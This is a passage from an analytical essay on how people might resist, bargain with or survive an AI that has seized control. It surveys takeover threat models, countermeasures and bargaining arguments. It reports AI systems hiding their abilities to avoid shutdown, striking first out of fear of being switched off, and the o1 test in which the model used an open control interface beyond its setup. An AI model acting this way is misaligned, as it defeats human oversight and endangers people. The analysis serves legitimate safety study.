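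An aligned AI would be a more dependable patron, but it would need a protected base of its own. Human allies could provide chips and electricity in a country that the entrenched AI could not or would not attack. If no such country remained, the aligned AI would have to hide on its enemy's hardware or run on very few chips and little electricity.

### What the AI would still need

Iran's closure of Hormuz worked through its effect on American voters, but a chokepoint against an AI would have to cut off something the machines needed, such as labour, electricity, chips or network connections.

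Human labour is the broadest of these for now. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every person had died. It would have to run power stations, repair buildings, mine quartz and turn it into chips, and build the robots to do all this. Lee points out that many of the remaining human jobs are spread across the world. If the AI needs a mineral from Chile, somebody at the mine has to do the last 1% of the work that machines can't.

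They disagree widely about when this dependence will end. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she has said it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Lee bases his estimate on how slowly delivery robots and self-driving cars spread after they first worked. Cotra expects much more intelligent AI to speed up robotics, and she expects anyone who automates chip production to make strong profits. Self-driving cars are reasonable evidence that going from a prototype to a large fleet can take a long time, but human engineers developed them, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly AI researchers could do it.

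The AI's dependence on human workers would weaken before it ended. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of an industry. At *adequacy*, machines can barely keep producing without people. At *parity*, losing the machines would slow production more than losing the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if people left. A general strike could stop AI production before adequacy, but could only slow it afterwards. If machines could keep 5% of production going alone, a strike would badly hurt the AI, but it could use that 5% to build more robots.

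An AI that needs willing workers is not entrenched, but Cotra considers it plausible that an AI could keep control through threats or bribes while still depending on people for physical work. Organised refusal could do great damage if the AI needed tens of millions of workers, but if it needed only a few thousand, it could probably find enough people to coerce or persuade.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the argument into a bargaining model. Let θ be the share of its output that an AI could produce without people. Let γ be the damage people could do if cooperation broke down, as a share of the AI's maximum output, and let x be the share of all resources people need to be as well off as before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people would agree to leave them that much only if:

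x < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose people need 10% of resources and could destroy 2% of output. If the AI can produce 80% of its output alone, it would lose 22% without an agreement, which is more than people need, so an agreement is possible. If it can produce 95% alone, it would lose only 7% and would do better without one. Damage of a fixed size also becomes a smaller share as the AI's output grows. The model assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, which is the point Cotra and Lee dispute.

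Mohseni also finds that an AI's dependence on a group gives that group bargaining power only if no other supplier can replace it. If several groups can provide the same thing, the AI can play them off against each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Unskilled labour is therefore a weak chokepoint in a world of eight billion people, unless nearly everyone refuses together.

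Advanced chip factories look like a stronger chokepoint, because there are few of them and much of the necessary skill is held by specialists, many of them in Taiwan. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart it from the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that a capable enough AI will work it out by trial and error. Until then, states that controlled the factories could deny new chips to an AI in another country. The AI would still have the chips it already owned, so the pressure would build over years, much more slowly than it did after the closure of Hormuz. If the AI held the factories, people would have to attack a defended base to destroy them.

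A power company can easily cut electricity to a data centre, but an enemy would find it hard if the AI guards the power station. Long transmission lines are more exposed than the station, but an AI could put generators next to its computers.

People who used these chokepoints would also hurt themselves, as Iran did when it lost its own oil exports. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues that people can restrain AI only if they keep abilities that do not depend on it. If AI seldom fails, people have little reason to maintain those abilities, so they may keep too few to stay in control. A government has a reason to leave AI switched on if its hospitals can't work without it.

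### What officials tried in an exercise

RAND ran a two-hour exercise on a crisis of this kind, "Robot Insurgency", with four groups over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The 50 participants played the senior national security officials who advise the president. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the rest were RAND analysts.

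At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

The participants found that their best responses conflicted, because they wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI was. Either way, they favoured measures such as protecting infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

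Once the groups knew it was an AI, they all tried to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, but thought the government's ability to do this was poor. They asked for backup systems for food, finance and health care, and for a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet links they would need to coordinate anything. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

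The exercise shows which tools experienced people recommended, and that they thought most of those tools did not yet exist. It can't show whether any of them would work, because the participants made their recommendations in a discussion and never had to carry them out.

### Pulse weapons, an internet shutdown and hunter AIs

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) assesses three of the more drastic options for countering an AI that has spread around the world, can function without human maintainers and poses an imminent threat to humanity. Vermeer chose options that the United States might carry out alone and quickly. He told Vox that people often suggest such measures without asking whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

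A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. Covering even a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse to do this might take about 150 explosions. Nobody can be sure how much equipment they would disable, because buildings weaken the pulse and modern devices have some protection. The explosions could do enormous damage to the electricity supply and communications that people rely on, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the explosions might harm people's ability to fight more than the AI's.

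The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. The United States might be able to shut down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its core servers are American. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links. Vermeer considers it impossible to do this completely in time to be useful. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt hospitals, finance and the power grid, and it would only contain the AI, which people would then have to find and remove without the internet.

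Using specialised AI against the rogue AI could do less damage. One kind would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue AI and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are highly speculative. An AI with enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might also escape human control, and the restrictions needed to prevent that might cause it to lose.

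Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together beforehand and focus on preventing the crisis.

An entrenched AI would probably be harder to defeat than the one he describes. His hunter AI has an important advantage because people can give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI has to steal computing power from scattered machines. An entrenched AI would have its own data centres and the power stations and factories to support them. It could also connect its sites privately, so it would need the public internet less. Its base would be easier to find than copies scattered across the world's computers, but people would still have to get past its defences.

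## Limited aims, delay and skill against an entrenched AI

People who could not destroy an entrenched AI might still survive if it chose not to finish them off. Strong states have stopped short of conquest for several reasons, and not all of them would restrain an AI.

| Why strong states stopped short | Example | Could it restrain an entrenched AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters or rival elites | American voters tired of the war in Vietnam | It has no voters, though copies of it might disagree |
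| Other commitments | Stalin needed his troops for Berlin in 1944 | Yes, if it had better uses for its machines |
| Fear of a third power | Johnson feared a Chinese army in Vietnam | Only if another power could still hurt it |
| Value of the population | Governor Leutwein wanted the Herero as labourers | Only while people were worth more to it than the resources they used |
| A tolerable bargain | Israel returned the Sinai to Egypt for peace | Only if its goals left room for people and both sides trusted the deal |

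Most of these methods would help people survive, but not win. North Vietnam won partly because the Americans were fighting far from home and could leave. People trying to dislodge an entrenched AI would be attacking the base it depends on, so the AI would have the high stake in the war that Mack attributed to the weaker side.

### What an AI might gain by sparing people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) makes the most detailed case that a hostile AI would restrain itself. He considers a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than the best humans, that does not care about people but wants what they produce. He then removes people's protections against it one at a time.

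In the first version, governments can punish the AI for stealing, so it trades. In the second, governments have become too weak to punish it, but people can move to territory held by a rival AI, so the first AI takes less than it could to keep its producers from leaving. In the third, people have nowhere to go, and the AI can either take everything at once or tax them and leave them enough to keep producing.

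Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s its yearly income after that, and T its yearly income from taxing instead. Let δ be the value it puts on next year's income as a fraction of this year's. Taxing is better for the AI if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an entrenched AI could either take 100 now and 5 a year afterwards, or tax people 30 a year. It would choose the tax if δ, the weight it gives next year's income relative to this year's, were at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, since it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more predatory.

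In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. A patient AI pays them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI, no credible punishment and nowhere to flee.

An AI that held the whole world would already meet two of these conditions. The argument also depends on the AI gaining more from what people produce than it would from replacing them. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI he describes leaves mining to people because its computing power is worth more elsewhere.

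Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, answers this kind of argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than taking the other party's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Mohseni uses the same comparison, noting that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

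This objection is strong when the AI is entrenched, because it can then run its economy without people. Thompson's argument fits better before entrenchment, or where an AI holds only part of the world and wants imports.

### How cheap would it be to leave people alone?

An AI with no use for people might spare them because doing so would take almost none of its time or resources. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Over the long run, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could reach. A comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth.

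Yudkowsky uses a similar figure to argue the opposite, that even a tiny loss is a reason to refuse if there is no reason to agree. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. This is the same share as $77 out of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

The two writers agree that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, but they disagree about whether it would care at all. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight motive to spare them. Training might leave it with some concern for people, or some other power, perhaps an alien one, might reward it for sparing them. One reader of his article replied that he couldn't go above 10–15%. These are guesses about the goals of systems that don't exist yet, and evidence from past wars can't narrow the range much.

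A slight motive might also not be enough. Greenblatt gives impatience, mistakes and an industrial race between several AIs as possible reasons. Overall, he guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people and has a 25% chance of causing extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back rather than die passively as factories spread, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

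Levin's objection matters for anyone planning a resistance, because an AI might tolerate people who posed no threat but kill them if they started attacking its power lines. An AI could also ruin the environment outside but keep people alive in shelters. Greenblatt counts this as survival, but those people would have no base from which to resist.

### Would it have modest goals?

Sadat wanted a strip of the canal bank and could stop once he had it. An AI with a goal it could complete might also stop. Yudkowsky thinks companies are unlikely to build such an AI because they earn more from systems that keep working on hard problems. If one escaped, ran on a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another.

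His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a computer program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence within a task, but it doesn't show that the model wanted anything after the task was over.

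Yudkowsky adds that an AI with modest goals might build a more ambitious helper, because that would be an easy way to achieve those goals. In that case, the first AI's modest goals would not protect anyone.

Mohseni calculates how much an AI would have to care about people once it no longer needed them. Let α be the weight it gives to human welfare, between 0 and 1, and κ the output it could get from all the world's resources. As in his bargaining condition, x is the share of resources people need to match their welfare before AI, which is b here. To leave them that share, the AI needs at least:

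α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

With x = 0.1 and b = 0.63, the minimum weight is 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the minimum rises with κ in any units. As the AI finds more valuable uses for each acre, it has to care more about people to leave them any. If its goals can be satisfied, an extra acre is eventually worth little to it and the required weight stops rising.

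This need not contradict Greenblatt's claim that a tiny motive could be enough, because the two are considering different outcomes. Mohseni's standard is that people are as well off as they were before AI, with a large fixed share of the world's resources. Greenblatt requires only that they stay alive, and he counts resources far beyond the Earth, so the share they need is minute.

### Why a bargain might fail

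War usually destroys things that both sides could have kept, so both should prefer some settlement. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why they fight anyway. Each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its promises.

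To illustrate the promise problem, suppose people and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources. The AI has an 80% chance of winning a war and taking everything, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. If they fight, the AI can expect 80 − 10 = 70 units and people 20 − 10 = 10. Any agreement that gives the AI between 70 and 90 units is therefore better for both than war.

Now suppose the AI will have a 97% chance of winning next year. People could then expect 3 − 10 = −7 from fighting, so they would have to accept whatever it offered. If they foresee this, they may prefer to fight now rather than rely on an agreement that may not last. Stalin's agreements with the Baltic states, for example, lasted less than a year.

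Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems are especially likely between people and an AI of roughly human ability. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or see how it reaches decisions, and the two sides may interpret the same information differently. Mohseni adds that a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities if people would shut it down after discovering them. Even an aligned AI might do this if it valued continuing to operate.

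Mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes people who fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and an AI that expects them to shut it down. Both may then want to strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a simple game. Peace can last if the AI gains less from fighting than from cooperating. If it gains as much or more, people do better to attack first, and conflict is the only stable outcome. An AI that expects an attack has more to gain from fighting, so a threat meant to deter it could make war more likely.

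Early agreements have the best chance, because people still have something to bargain with. Thompson points out that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more, and an AI might do the same. But a limit works only as well as its enforcement, and Mohseni notes that the AI might later outthink the enforcers. Once people could neither punish the AI nor offer it anything, they would depend on it choosing to keep its word.

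### Rival AIs and disagreeing copies

Rivals restrained several of the stronger sides in past wars, but competition among AIs could have the opposite effect. In Thompson's model, people gain from competition because they can take their labour elsewhere, but in Greenblatt's account it may kill them because no AI in an industrial race can slow down without falling behind. Either could happen, depending again on whether people produce anything the AIs need, since rivals otherwise have no reason to compete for them.

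Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that an AI might not try to seize everything if it couldn't control the other AIs it would need to do so. This is the nearest equivalent to a leader's fear of his own generals. A superintelligence might solve this problem, and Thompson assumes it does.

Competition among an AI's copies could also wear down any restraint they started with. Mohseni considers copies that leave people a share of resources and altered copies that keep everything. If copies multiply in proportion to what they keep, the altered copies spread unless their expected penalty at least matches the share the others give up. Suppose the restrained copies leave people 10%. If monitors catch half of the altered copies and take away 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15% and the restrained copies survive. If monitors catch only a fifth, it is 6% and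 the altered copies take over. A single entrenched AI might prevent this by policing itself, but people could no longer make it do so.

### When time favours the stronger side

North Vietnam could wait for American voters to lose patience. The ratio of resources also mattered less in that war because it changed slowly. If one country's economy grows by 3% a year and another's by 1%, the ratio between them rises by only about 8% in four years, while politics can change a great deal.

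An AI's industrial base might grow much faster. Suppose it starts ten times as large as its challenger's and doubles every year, while the challenger's doubles every two years:

| Years | AI's base | Challenger's base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 20 to 1 |
| 4 | 160 | 4 | 40 to 1 |
| 6 | 640 | 8 | 80 to 1 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 32 | 320 to 1 |

The challenger quadruples in four years but still falls further behind. Japan also fell further behind the United States between 1941 and 1944, but more slowly.

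The result depends on the growth rates, which nobody knows. If both sides double every year, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. If the challenger doubles every six months while the AI still doubles every year, the challenger catches up in a little over three years. It might grow faster because it can copy designs that the AI had to invent.

By the same arithmetic, a raid that destroys half of the AI's base at any point sets it back by one year. Destroying nine tenths sets it back by about 3.3 years, but the AI needs about 6.6 years to regain its old ratio to the challenger, because the challenger keeps growing meanwhile. Raids on that scale could gain the challenger a great deal of time, but they would have to get through the AI's defences.

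### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a lead could grow even if both sides followed the same rules. Countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same share of world output. But once machines do all the work, a country can turn its output into more machine labour, which produces more output, so growth itself speeds up. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate rises with its size:

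Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. With k at 1/600 and time in years, two economies of 60 and 40 start out growing at 10% and 6.7% a year. After five years their outputs are 120 and 60, so the larger one has 67% of the total. After nine years they are 600 and 100, and its share is 86%. In year ten the larger economy's output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can illustrate the general pattern of growth but can't forecast it.

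Davidson considers four objections:

- **Trade.** Countries that trade grow together, so a leader with a quarter of world output would face a bloc with three quarters. It would need more than half to start with. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%.
- **Self-sufficiency.** No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third for a while. Davidson thinks a leader might accept that, since very fast growth would soon make up the loss.
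- **Technological diffusion.** Followers can copy what the leader had to invent. He finds this the most convincing objection, because companies in the leading country would want to sell their products abroad and use factories there.
- **Precedent.** If 51 equal partners combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 might later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to begin. A government that controls the whole leading economy has less to fear.

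He concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. An entrenched AI could probably coordinate that effort better than any government, and it would have no companies lobbying to export, so the diffusion and precedent objections are weaker against it. The trade objection remains strong because, if the AI held only one country, the others would have a good reason to trade with one another and not with it.

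Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thinks Davidson overestimates how quickly technology would spread. Human engineers take months or years to buy a foreign product, take it apart and build their own version. If the leader's research ran 100 times faster than normal, the product would be obsolete by the time they finished, and a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. Fewer people would also know any secrets for spies to learn.

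Davidson answered that followers would have capable AI too, so copying would speed up along with invention. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help if the followers' systems were nearly as good as the leader's. They still disagreed about how far behind the followers would be and how quickly the leader could turn better software into factories. Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing for people who face an entrenched AI and have no comparable AI of their own. A challenger with a good aligned AI, however, might copy fast enough to keep up.

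Factories are likely to be the slower part. Davidson calculates that a company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings would have to double them every month for nine months, to $512 trillion, to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. He had estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reaches general human ability. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later said that faster doubling would be more plausible if AI software improved rapidly beforehand.

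*Decisive Economic Advantage* describes 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower under different assumptions about research, deployment and computing power. In 40–60% of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's while the gap was still growing. The median time was about ten years when better AI sped up AI research, and some runs took only three years. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions chosen, so they are not probabilities. The model also leaves out war, alliances and third parties.

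Its finding that weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late is probably more reliable, because it follows from compound growth. When the follower waited until the leader had five times its income and then tried to restrict both research and computing power, it avoided the 100-fold gap in only 12% of the runs driven by faster AI research, but in more than 90% of those driven by accumulating hardware.

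Fast growth must eventually slow as technology approaches its limits, and Davidson expects followers to catch up then. The leader could prevent this by taking resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so followers could not catch up with whoever collected the rest just by waiting. Survivors might still gain from delay if they stayed hidden and the AI ignored them. Waiting makes sense for a challenger who hopes to dislodge the AI only if a better aligned AI is on the way or the challenger is growing faster than the entrenched one.

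### Could people outfight it?

Against people alone, an entrenched AI would probably have the advantage in skill as well. AISafety.info argues that people would beat chimpanzees even if their numbers were equal, and that a superintelligence would beat people for the same reason. Anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner, even without being able to predict his moves. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, also compares people to chimpanzees in BBC Science Focus. He cites a simulated dogfight contest run by an American defence research agency, in which an AI beat a human pilot 15 to 0, partly with split-second shots that no human could make.

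An AI would not have to be superintelligent to outmatch human planners. Karnofsky estimates in Cold Takes that whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036 and takes much less computing power to run than to train. If it is even roughly right, the AI could set thousands of copies against every human staff officer.

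The chess comparison leaves out the material shortages that make belligerents weak. Chess players start with equal pieces and see the whole board, but a general without fuel can't make up for it with better thinking. Simulated dogfights also provide little evidence about running supplies or holding territory. Yudkowsky and Soares make the general case that humans would lose in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review in Lawfare, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity is an open question that the book does not settle.

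The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments usually assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. If success is uncertain, the AI has more to weigh before it tries. Success is least certain for an AI that still has to seize power from a small start. An entrenched AI has already taken that difficult step, and it would have material strength as well as skill.

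### AI models in simulated crises

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, February 2026) describes war games run by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy there. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played one another in simulated nuclear crises. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 matches. Models launched larger strategic strikes three times. The university's summary makes the weaker claim that models made threats in 95% of the games.

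The games are some evidence that current models don't hold back from escalation by default, at least when playing national leaders in a game with no real deaths. The models may simply have treated it as a game. The results don't show that AI is better at strategy than people, because the models only played one another. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary that builds on this research, argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and that machines are unlikely to make launch decisions.

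An entrenched AI might be far more careful than these models, since a nuclear war could destroy its power stations, or less careful if its base were deep underground. Twenty-one games between chatbots can't show which is more likely.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases in which a tiny force with somewhat better technology and strategy defeated enormous opponents.

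Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, while the Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, lost control of the capital in 1520 and fought his way out with heavy losses. The next year he returned and captured the city. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

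Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain this. He thinks 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could not have conquered Mexico. In his view, the Europeans also had more experience with this kind of conquest and were better at judging whom to threaten, befriend or betray. He concludes that an AI could take over from a small start with an advantage that was real but not enormous.

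One objection is that the conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew that concession after reading three histories of the conquests. Afonso is his best evidence, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. But Afonso took ports, where his good ships gave him an advantage, and did not try to conquer the empires behind them.

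Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs, so the two sides were roughly equal in numbers. Many of the local warriors had their own reasons to fight, chiefly resentment of Aztec rule, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them. Cortés used a small force to take the lead of a large coalition, so his victory is not an example of a small army beating a large one.

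These cases are therefore better evidence about how an AI might gain power than about how anyone might take it back. Human societies are full of rivalries that an AI could exploit, as Cortés did. But an entrenched AI that needed no people could not be brought down by resentful subjects deserting it. A challenger would have to win over some of its copies instead, and nobody knows whether they would have grievances like the Tlaxcalans'.

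### When both sides have a capable AI

If an aligned AI could plan and fight as well as the entrenched one, neither would have an advantage in skill. Paul Christiano states a version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019): for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. Under this assumption, if people with aligned AI held 99% of the world's resources, they could act as 99 groups, each copying what the unaligned AI did with its 1%, and expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

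Christiano's idea is reassuring when people start with most of the resources. Against an entrenched AI, they would start with few. A challenger with a tenth of the resources could expect at most about a tenth of the influence, and might end up with less in a war, because the larger side can concentrate its forces and destroy the smaller one. Biddle's point that numbers count for more once both armies fight well would also apply.

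The aligned AI might also fight at a disadvantage. Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to people will act on some of their mistakes, and that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that such an AI would follow what people would want on reflection, such as gaining resources while keeping them in control, rather than their every short-term wish. That might solve the problem in principle, but commanders in a fast war would have little time to reflect.

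An aligned AI would also have people to protect. Its enemy could poison farmland or release a disease without losing anything it cared about, while the aligned AI would have to spend resources on food and medicine. The Boer commandos faced a similar problem when the British burned the farms their families lived on.

The aligned AI might make up for this if it were better than its opponent, as a later system could be. At 10 to 1, each of its units would have to be between 10 and 100 times as effective, depending on which of Lanchester's laws applied. If the ratio had grown to 40 to 1, each would have to be 40 to 1,600 times as effective. Meanwhile, the entrenched AI could use its much larger stock of chips to improve itself. A better design would therefore help most if it arrived early or revealed a weakness that the entrenched AI could not repair in time.
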